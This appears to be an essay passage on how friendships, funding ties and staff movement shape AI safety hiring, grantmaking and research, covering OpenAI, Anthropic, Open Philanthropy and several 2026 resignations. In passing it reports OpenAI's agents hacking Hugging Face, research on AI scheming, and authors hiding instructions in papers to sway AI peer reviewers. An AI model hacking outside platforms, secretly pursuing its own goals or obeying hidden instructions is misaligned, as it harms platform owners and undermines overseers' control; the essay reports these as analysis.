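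The survey can't establish whether they were right. Michaels recruited from online groups for EA members and job seekers, so she was less likely to reach people who had found work quickly. She did not interview employers, and the respondents were interested in many causes besides AI. She also points out that looking for work is miserable in most fields. With several hundred applicants for one post, even a fair employer would disappoint nearly all of them. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, someone who helps run a large EA job board recalls about 500 applicants for a single round of adviser posts.

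Experienced professionals complained that after taking an introductory course in AI safety, they applied for jobs well within their abilities and were rejected early, with no explanation. A field-builder who had talked to dozens of them at conferences argued in 2025 that they lacked "context", meaning familiarity with the field's books, arguments, leading figures and recent history, including the collapse of FTX. Open Philanthropy had rejected one of them for a chief of staff job in the first round. After going to an EA conference, this person said, "Oh, I get it now."

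The field-builder guessed that organizations filled 30% to 50% of paid posts without an ordinary open round, using referrals, short contracts or volunteers they already knew. A reader put the figure at more than 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones, though neither person had counted. If the reader is roughly right, people with long careers in other fields, who would usually seek senior posts, are the least likely to find an open round.

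The field-builder also expected employers to prefer a less experienced insider for many senior posts, because they did not want to argue with an older recruit about which risks mattered. Respondents to Michaels's survey cited age as a barrier 11 times. One reader of the 2025 post complained of bias against older people and in favour of left-wing, secular views. Another, who had just turned 50, had found people receptive and thought the move was no harder than any other change of field.

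### Shared aims without friendship

Much of this "context" shows only that a candidate is familiar with the movement, but it is treated as evidence that they share its aims. Employers have good reason to ask whether a candidate takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Whether the candidate has read the right books or can name the movement's leaders is much less relevant. A manager at a small AI governance group who deliberately hired beyond the usual circle said that candidates needed to have thought seriously about the risks and to believe that powerful AI might arrive soon, but did not need to know the phrase "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI might come to surpass people).

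An employer can check whether a stranger is sincere about reducing the risks from AI. MATS scores applicants' written accounts of how their work would do so. Its overview calls the score a cheap and effective screen, but advises against trusting it blindly. Applicants can learn what to write, and they have more reason to do so as places become harder to get. A friend who has heard someone's opinions for five years is harder to fool, which gives referral an advantage, but only for judging sincerity.

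Open tests suit jobs where a few hours' work is a fair sample of the job, such as programming, data analysis, editing and much of operations. They also suit specialists in security or communications, whom safety researchers are unlikely to know socially. Some specialists don't need to join the field. One EA member connects lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience with organizations that need them for a particular project. Junior researchers' promise is hard to see in a short test, so a paid course or trial is better for them than either a work test or a friend's opinion.

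Referral is most useful for posts where good work takes years to recognize, such as leading a research programme or running an organization. A seven-hour test can't show how someone treats the people they manage, but a former colleague may have seen it. These posts also carry the most authority over money and people, though, so a mistaken recommendation does the most damage. A friend's word is a good reason to shortlist a candidate for chief executive, but before making an offer, the board should ask someone with no tie to the candidate to speak to former employers and subordinates.

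## Friends, partners and former colleagues inside the AI companies

The AI companies recruited from the same small pool of people as the charities and funders, so friendships, marriages and old working relationships soon connected them. Some of these ties became public in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

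### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger deal, with $10 million a year in general support for three years and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with another board member. He planned to attend meetings at OpenAI about once a week, where he expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought most of the benefit would come from this partnership, and saw the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage.

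Those relationships may also have affected the advice Open Philanthropy received. It wanted to get close to one of the few leading AI research companies, and it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as two of them largely from the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also consulted other AI companies and safety organizations, and the advice was right about OpenAI's importance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group devoted only to reducing risk. But advisers who had chosen to work at OpenAI would probably have rated it highly anyway.

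*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay written soon afterwards, described the grant as Open Philanthropy's largest ever and as the price of a board seat. It warned that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that this would draw attention and money away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff declare personal ties internally, but since August 2017 the funder has generally not published them, partly to protect privacy. Outsiders can therefore seldom examine later grants in the same way.

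### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Within four years, several of the people it knew best there had left. Dario and Daniela Amodei and a group of their OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals, in 2021. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, left OpenAI's board the same year. He could hardly have kept overseeing OpenAI's safety work while his wife and brother-in-law ran a competitor.

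Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role in 2022 and 2023. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) describes its seven founders as the team that built GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He knows that many of them had attended the same camp at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He also describes them agreeing in a tent there that they could not trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but admits that he imagined this scene. It is documented that colleagues who had worked together for years started a new organization together, much as Redwood's founders did, though with far more money.

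Much of Anthropic's early money came from people already known in AI safety. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz also investing. FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Three of the main funders of AI safety therefore owned part of Anthropic while also paying other people to study its dangers.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, one ten-thousandth of the company is worth $150 million. An investor may sincerely want the company to be safe, and people there may listen to him because he owns part of it. But a researcher who depends on that investor's grants has an extra reason to be careful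 about criticizing the company.

### What passed along the ties

Staff moved between the companies, the charities and the funders. Christiano worked at OpenAI and ARC before becoming head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reports that Jacob Hilton, who now runs ARC, also came from OpenAI. Others joined the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after almost seven years at the funder he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might come and how dangerous it might be.

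Such moves give a company people who have thought for years about the harm it might do. They also make employees of some of the people most likely to judge it. Vendrov thinks Anthropic's staff want to be seen as good by the thinkers they admire, and that this is why the company keeps hiring those thinkers.

Information, including gossip, also travelled through these networks. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls lying awake at two in the morning and messaging a stranger on Twitter who was known for probing language models. The stranger answered at once and sent him on to a friend, who said he knew one of Anthropic's co-founders well and did not trust him at all. People rarely put such warnings in writing, and Vendrov, a junior employee, had no way to check this one.

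The friend also said he had professional training in getting people to keep talking. An FBI agent had told Anthropic's staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably targeting them already, and Vendrov considered reporting the call to the company's security team. He decided he had revealed only general thoughts. Talking openly with the friend had brought him a warning, but it could also have led him to reveal secrets.

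Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is the clearest example of influence, because it gave a funder a formal say in how a leading company handled safety. In November 2023 the board, which by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. This showed the limits of board influence, since the board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out against the wishes of staff and investors.

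### Warnings, access and a voice inside

Outsiders can see very little of what happens inside an AI company. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Worried employees can at least tell friends that something is wrong, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing details. Someone who visits every week, as Karnofsky planned to, may notice a change of direction long before the company announces it.

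Outside testers need a company's cooperation, and testers who have worked at one know what to ask for. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR published an investigation into how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Personal ties may have made such work easier. But a company also has its own reasons to let testers in, especially after an embarrassing incident, so it is hard to say how much those ties help.

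Employees who worry about AI can also object to a plan before it is final. Vendrov found Anthropic's leaders very responsive to criticism. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained to the whole office that this set the wrong tone and that he would rather they served rice and beans. But Vendrov had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, and he found that the company had already made most of those decisions and was pursuing work such as automating customer support to earn money for training bigger models.

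Sources told Transformer's reporter that people generally handle the tension between companies and their overseers in good faith. These sources were presumably part of the network themselves, but their account fits Vendrov's description of colleagues who argued openly and took the dangers seriously.

### Criticizing friends

Someone whose partner or closest friends work at a company may hesitate to attack it. Habryka's notes in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* contain a possible example. He wrote in October 2022 that several influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments or threaten their authors with sanctions. One subject of those posts and comments was OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment seriously. None of the people who complained had posted a reply.

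Habryka thought they were mostly concerned about reputation. They also objected to discussions of gene drives against malaria and of research to raise human intelligence, so loyalty to friends at OpenAI was at most part of the reason. Still, they tried to settle a public argument through a private request to the person who ran the website, which would have been much harder for a stranger.

Employers restrict criticism more directly. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts before publication. Most of their comments were about how the work would look. Researchers learned not to start projects they might never be able to publish. Independent researchers don't face this review, but their independence is worth less if they withhold criticism for the sake of friends at the companies.

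By late 2026 many people were willing to criticize Anthropic in public. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the day before the company's shares went on sale, a public statement about the risks it was taking gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates and winners of the highest prizes in computing and mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and that Hendrycks directs, led the statement, so at least one prominent safety organization was prepared to attack the company. The statement is weaker evidence that junior researchers in Berkeley whose grants come from Anthropic's early investors were willing to do the same, because they have much more to lose than a Nobel laureate.

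### Trusting the leaders' character

In January 2023, while explaining why he wanted to close the Lightcone Offices, Habryka summarized Anthropic's plan as he understood it. He thought the company's leaders believed that they were the good guys, that building powerful models would give them a seat at the table, and that they would then behave more carefully than anyone else. He did not think this was certain to fail, but it depended on trusting those leaders, and he wrote that he could judge their moral character only marginally better than he could judge that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race.

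FTX had collapsed two months earlier. Habryka was describing the limits of his own judgement and did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of fraud. But he had spent almost a decade building institutions for this community, and if he could not tell, members further from the centre had little chance. Karnofsky and a few others knew the leaders much better, but Karnofsky was married to one of them, so a stranger could hardly treat his opinion as independent.

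A public written commitment lets people who know no one at a company check whether it kept its promise. If a company commits to letting outsiders test each new model before release, anyone can later ask whether it did. The company may still weaken or abandon the commitment, but people can notice and complain.

Personal trust also helped Anthropic recruit. Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI, where he would have worked with a friend, when one of Anthropic's co-founders invited him in for a chat. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov could not have checked any of these claims, but he writes that, in retrospect, this was the moment he decided to join.

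He soon had doubts about the work but suppressed them because he could not win the arguments with his colleagues. A recruiter had asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as the founders had. The company had only about 40 people then, but they did not all want the same thing. One day at lunch, somebody said that they were all there because they feared human extinction. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject.

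Vendrov wrote this from memory more than three years later and gives only the gist of what people said. He also warns that he remembers the most emotional moments best. He is clearer about the company's policy staff, who he says explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. If the staff succeed, far more people will depend on the character of leaders they have never met.

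### The Mechanize dispute

In 2025, three people from Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress, founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data to help AI replace human workers. According to a reader on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million as part of its work on the dangers of AI. Chris Leong, a member of the forum, called the founding of Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons".

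Leong used "the commons" to mean a habit of talking freely. He argued that a forecasting group needs staff with different views, and that outsiders need to be able to share what they know with them. Both depend on an understanding that nobody will use the knowledge to make money by speeding AI up. He thought that once people lose confidence in that understanding, trust suffers throughout the community and funders have less reason to support such groups. He wanted the groups to choose their employees more carefully.

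Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, defended the company on the forum. He expected faster AI to bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm great enough to outweigh them. He also thought that automating software work was unlikely to set off runaway progress. Leong asked why Barnett had not stayed at Epoch. Leong suspected that money had biased the founders' judgement, but admitted having no way of knowing.

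Another reader thought Leong was asking for two incompatible things. If Epoch hired only people who expected powerful AI soon and feared it, its forecasts would repeat the opinions it had hired for. This reader had found it refreshing to hear one of Mechanize's founders say they believed AI able to match people at most tasks was 30 to 40 years away. Somebody else replied that there must be people who expect slow progress, or are unsure, and still don't want to speed it up. Epoch could hire them, though it would have fewer candidates.

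The critics did not identify any secret the founders had used or any promise they had broken. The dispute is therefore better evidence that people who share information informally may disagree about its purpose than that they will leak it. The simple model of repeated dealings assumes that both sides can recognize cheating. Barnett thought faster AI was good for the world, so by his own standards he had betrayed nobody, and a check on his honesty would not have predicted what he did.

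Leong's answer was to hire for wisdom and responsibility as well as skill. He would have accepted someone with opinions opposite to his own if they had those qualities. But an employer who tries to judge wisdom will be tempted to find it in people who agree with him. A written rule about how staff may use unpublished information would at least have made the limits clear, though it could not have stopped them from using the general understanding of AI they had gained at Epoch.

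### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

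Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

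Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the episode, concludes that the two men had never really disagreed about the facts.

These replies count against the idea that people inside the companies cannot speak frankly, but they also show that speaking frankly settles little. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, writes that Hubinger means what he says about extinction and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, and that many of their colleagues at Anthropic are terrified. People with friends at the company could have heard this at dinner for years, but most of the public could not, so an early warning passed between friends would have done little for them. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels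 AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention surged after Coxon's posts and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, though one person can account for several of those.

### Whether to leave

A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says he is not judging those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must win the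 race because its rivals, or China, would do worse.

Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he fears that others are now doing the same. He also has an interest in the matter, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and his letter invites its readers to help. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

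The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that someone less conscientious would take the job. Benton reports that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped between that risk and the fear that, if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The argument is much stronger for a safety researcher than for someone in Coxon's job, because a careless replacement on a safety team could do real damage. If another researcher would have made the models just as capable, Coxon's departure changed little inside the company, while many people heard his public warning. Coxon described colleagues who were resigned to the race and tried to do their own part of it safely.

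Personal ties have not stopped the race between AI companies. Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and staff at the two companies have many friends in common, but each company still fears falling behind the other. Benton adds that companies could currently be breaking competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together. A few friends can agree over dinner to start a charity, but they can't hold back two companies with investors, customers and thousands of employees that way.

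Benton left Anthropic about ten days before Coxon did, and was about to join METR. He wants companies to report dangerous incidents, disclose how fast their models are improving and submit to independent assessment. His experience should help METR know where to look, but that kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. Vendrov writes that he has very little idea what is happening at Anthropic now, only three years after the events in his memoir. METR will need new informants or a right to inspect if it is to know what the company is doing in 2029.

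## What happened when the field outgrew its friendships

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 people form 1,225 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500. When a group doubles in size, it needs roughly four times as many relationships for everyone to know everyone, but each member has no more free time than before.

If a person can know 150 people well, they can know everyone in a group of 151, but only about 14% of a field of 1,100, the size that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for AI safety. That share falls as the field grows, even if no friendships end. Someone with 150 friends among the technical researchers would have known about half of them in 2022, when there were about 300, and about a quarter in 2025, when there were about 600. The researchers they didn't know also applied for grants and jobs.

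### Vouching at second hand

A funder can ask a friend about a stranger, but this also works less well as a field grows. The best person to vouch for someone is usually a colleague, and few people have worked closely with 150 others. Suppose everyone has worked with 20 people, picked at random from the field. In a group of 151, two people who have never worked together have a better than 95% chance of sharing a former colleague. In a field of 1,100, the chance is about 31%. Without a shared colleague, a recommendation has to pass through at least two people, and the funder may not know how carefully the one who worked with the stranger judges people.

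People tend to work with friends of friends, so two members of the same circle nearly always have a colleague in common, but people from different circles may have none. As a result, some applicants are as easy to place as they would have been in the early days, while others are almost impossible to place.

By the 2020s AI safety had several such circles. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer aog names two as perhaps the most influential. One includes MIRI, LessWrong, the company Conjecture and the campaign groups Control AI and Pause AI. Its members think disaster is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic, and focuses on practical safety techniques for the kinds of AI that companies already build. A recommendation from one circle may carry little weight in the other.

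Small circles also make original work more likely, in aog's view, because people who share a framework can develop ideas that would seem odd to outsiders. Redwood's research on AI control, which grew out of a conversation with a funder, is a good example.

### The complaint of 2022

*EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022) argues against relying on friends. Its author worked at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that received MATS's early grants. The post is about EA in general, but the author mostly knew the part concerned with human extinction. Many large donors, including Open Philanthropy, did not take general applications and found most of their grantees through their own searches and contacts. The author asked how many physicists share a group house with the person who evaluates their grants at the National Science Foundation.

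The post lists several kinds of harm, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that friends criticize each other less, because they are slower to notice flaws in each other's views and reluctant to mention the ones they do notice. The author pointed to a forum member who had created a separate account just for giving negative opinions. The private requests to Habryka to delete posts from LessWrong also fit. But nobody can say how much criticism went unvoiced, because it left no record.

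Recruiting through friends also keeps a movement narrow in language, nationality, race and skills. EA was narrow in these ways, and job seekers believed that getting hired depended on contacts. It is harder to say how much of the narrowness was due to friendship, because a movement that began in Oxford and the Bay Area would have been short of people from elsewhere even if it had advertised every job.

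The author predicted that as the community grew, either people who relied on their contacts would become less effective, or the community would break up into groups small enough to run on personal ties. This prediction has the firmest basis, since it follows from the arithmetic. The circles that aog describes look like the second outcome, although beliefs divide them at least as much as friendships do.

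The post also warned that employers who hire through friends come to assume that everyone shares their values, and are unprepared when someone without those values joins. FTX collapsed about ten weeks after the post appeared. The last harm the post described was to EA's reputation, because outsiders who know nobody in a closed group may conclude that something is wrong with it.

The author was least sure that EA relied unusually heavily on connections, because they had no data on other communities. They were most confident that some level of reliance is harmful, but did not know what that level is or whether EA had passed it.

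One reader replied that, in their experience, most other large philanthropy depends on inside connections even more than EA does. Academic funders depend on them less, the reader said, but favour people with qualifications from elite universities who know how to write for their reviewers. In EA, by contrast, a stranger could sometimes attract attention and even money by posting something useful on the forum. The reader warned that their experience of other funders might not be typical and asked people who had dealt with them to share their own. The author accepted that the reader might know more about other funders, but answered that EA should still try to stay ahead of them.

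Neither side had figures, so it is still unclear who relies on connections most. Even if foundations in other fields rely on them more, that doesn't help an able applicant whom nobody at a fund knows. One reader of the post had applied twice, unsuccessfully, to a programme that asked for a reference, preferably from someone its organizer knew. The reader could not tell whether the reference was the reason, and neither can anyone else who is turned down in this way.

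Another reader saw no reason to accept the drawbacks of formality before growth made it necessary, and worried that hiring more outsiders would lead to bad hires. This reader argued that people in EA share useful ways of thinking as well as a mission. The author guessed that about half of this apparent similarity was really shared jargon and manner of speaking. If that is even roughly right, an interviewer who feels instant rapport with a candidate has learned less about how the candidate thinks than it seems.

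### Cameras and time sheets

In *EA is a global community—but should it be?* (2022), David Manheim argued that a community can trust by default only while it is small, and that EA had already grown past that point. He wrote this in the month FTX collapsed, and said he had been much too trusting himself.

Manheim distinguished between naive and sophisticated trust, using his time as a graduate student at RAND, a policy research institute. He used to leave his wallet on his desk, sometimes for an hour. Then someone had something stolen, and everyone received an email warning that the thief would be expelled and that the institute would review its security footage if it had to. Manheim had never noticed the cameras. Staff also reviewed time sheets, and questioned a student who had billed two 16-hour days in one week, though the student had really worked those hours. People at RAND could be relaxed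 about trust because cheating was difficult. Manheim called this sophisticated trust, and thought EA had relied on naive trust, without such safeguards.

This distinction removes much of the reason to fear that checks must destroy trust. Manheim enjoyed a high-trust office for more than a year without knowing that anyone was checking. The New York diamond dealers had similar checks in their posted photographs and arbitrators. But a camera can catch a thief much more easily than it can a grantmaker who favours friends or a researcher who has quietly stopped making progress.

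Manheim didn't say how large a group can get before trust by default fails, and the failure probably depends as much on how much there is to lose as on size. He observed that trusting people not to take your wallet is very different from letting someone run a large charity with no real oversight.

He saw two solutions. EA could build institutions to certify its members or organizations, which would be expensive and painful and in effect turn it into a church. Or it could stop trying to be one global community. He preferred the second, with local groups paying for their own events, and with conferences on particular causes replacing general ones.

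Readers raised good objections. An organizer from outside the main hubs said that friendships keep volunteers involved, and that the only people they knew with full-time jobs at EA organizations credited the general conferences. Another reader pointed out that an employee with a complaint has more people to tell in a large community than in a small one, which is again the argument for network closure. The same reader wanted even more trust, with clear ethical rules and expulsion for people who broke them. Manheim replied that the proposal included no way to build that trust. Expulsion also requires a way to find out what happened, which the merchants who shunned Abūn ben Sadaqa seem to have lacked.

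### Who belonged

Growth also brought more money and status, which gave people more reason to care about who was in the inner circle. In notes from October 2022, later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka said these pressures had become much worse since the Lightcone Offices and Constellation opened. Even he worried about being left out of some important circle or event.

Habryka also described feeling strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices. He gave in, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. His account is better evidence than a complaint from someone who was excluded, because he was admitting his own mistake. But it is only one account, and he did not say how many people he turned away. The loss may have been serious in a field that began with people whom academics found odd.

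Many alignment researchers told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that distance from the core of the community had improved their thinking. Some people he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away. Habryka did not know whether their work had improved. He also suspected that he was inventing sophisticated reasons to dislike a scene that had simply become more professional.

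His colleague Ben Pace had noticed the same change, and thought many newcomers were there for an interesting, well-paid job and lacked a deep desire to do what was right. If he was right, the shared purpose that had discouraged cheating was weakening just as the number of strangers grew. But Pace had no measure of people's motives, and older members of a movement often suspect younger ones of careerism.

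### What a close circle does to ideas

Friends who hire each other also read, review and repeat each other's work. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this happens in AI safety while at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. They examined the field's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

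In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about how to do the most good. The student decides on a career reducing AI risks, takes a job building language models, and follows safety research through papers posted on those forums. The student's worries, career plan and reading all come from the same community. As people like this spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, they bring the community's ideas with them.

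The study explains how a small circle's beliefs could outlast the circle. But it describes a single community, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. A physics student who joins a physics society, reads physics books and becomes a physicist has followed a similar path. The study also doesn't establish that any particular belief is wrong.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps who wrote papers with whom, using 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers in 68.2% of theirs. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random,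 they almost never got a separation this strong.

Safety was only slightly more closed than ethics, a field not known for group houses. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the Berkeley circle's work appeared, and it must include many university researchers with no ties to Berkeley. It is therefore better evidence of how academic specialists collaborate, which is mostly with each other, than of the effects of friendship. Roytburg and Miller did find that links between the camps depend on a few people. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 90.7%.

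The field's own members have complained of insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field. They disagreed about what mistakes it had made, but excessive insularity was among the most common themes. According to the follow-up post *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, four of them thought that many people in the field do not think enough for themselves. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of Pause AI, suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept to themselves to avoid working with people who saw things differently or whom they considered stupid. One reader had not experienced this, and attributed the insularity to something like trauma from two decades of being ignored by established scientists.

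We can't tell from seventeen hand-picked people how common these opinions are. One reader pointed out that when a few of them raised a theme, we can't infer what the others thought about it. In a discussion of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, someone also objected that the interviewees were culturally and intellectually close to Open Philanthropy. If so, their complaints about insularity are more striking, but people further away, who might have had different complaints, were not asked.

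Transformer's article on insularity cites the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of an AI model do, as an example of how closeness may have distorted research. Dan Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm misguided and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore academic conferences and rediscover existing methods.

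Grants do not seem to have made interpretability fashionable. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) found only about $1 million in grants for it, and about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Anthropic's example may still have drawn people in, since a company's spending on its own research would not appear among grants. But researchers also follow fashions in fields where few of them are friends with funders.

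The other example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Critics compared research on it to attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. They noted that most of the papers reporting scheming were by a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. The critics took the danger seriously and wanted more careful evidence. Their warning about bias was reasonable, but a group that shares a fear can also be right, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face within a year or so of the critics' paper.

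The best protection against such bias is for someone outside the circle to repeat the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, although nine discussed their own limitations. One person classified all the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not examine a matching set of other AI papers, so these checks may be just as rare across AI research.

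### The trouble with peer review

Defenders of the field's habits answer that the usual remedy, peer review, is slow and often bad. Hobbhahn complains of the delay, but reviewing is also difficult, compulsory and unpaid, and overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. Transformer reports that one leading conference had to condemn the practice and ban authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before any review. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organization FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference takes place. LessWrong users offer detailed criticism within days.

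This is a good reason to publish before review but a much weaker reason never to seek review, since a researcher can post a paper today and submit it to a conference next month. Safety researchers outside the universities also told Krueger that they avoided academic venues not only for lack of time but also because they did not know how to write machine learning papers.

A safety researcher commenting on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* agreed that academic journals had rejected some good ideas. But the researcher had not really understood how research worked until attending a big machine learning conference, and thought that much of what people do to get published improves their work. Explaining an idea to a reviewer who has never heard of LessWrong is tedious, but it forces an author to state assumptions that friends would not question.

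The circle has also become more open. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and agencies entered the field, and 2024 was a record year for founding new groups. A researcher whom the Berkeley circle ignores now has more places to apply. The people who were there first are still influential, and some of them now advise or work for governments.

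### How the field looked from outside in 2026

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Most were men and nearly all were white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which attributes the small turnout to the movement's years of working through experts, executives and policymakers behind closed doors. Most people respond to the field with "Who are you guys?", says Akshyae Singh, who helps online video makers explain the dangers of AI.

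The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that a mass movement would help. He fears that it would take up popular causes such as stopping data centres and neglect the risk of extinction, and he considers experts' credibility one of the field's greatest strengths. Alex McCoy, who organizes left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Both may be right. But experts can rely on their credibility only if the public believes they are independent, and that autumn several writers argued that the field's experts were not.

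Public attention surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. McQue (2026) wrote a guide to the competing camps for American public radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Greenwood (2026) satirized the field in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining a world that neglects experienced aviation engineers and pays new graduates and eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire is partly fair, since experienced professionals did struggle to get into AI safety. But it treats as absurd a danger that Nobel laureates took seriously enough to sign November's public statement.

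A friendlier critic, the blogger Venkatesh Rao, had known many insiders for almost 20 years. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) says the movement is good at quantifying uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model. Its members readily change an estimate from 80% to 60%, but find it much harder to accept that another culture or profession might see something their framework misses. This may be the most convincing account of how friendship could harm research. Friends with the same training will catch each other's calculation errors, but are likely to share the same premises. Rao offers this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it.

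Other writers drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same ties. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists in Silicon Valley planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown, working through a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Three weeks later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies. Friendships are poor evidence for either claim. People who share funders and houses often say similar things at the same time without any plan, and many of them disagree about whether to slow AI down at all.

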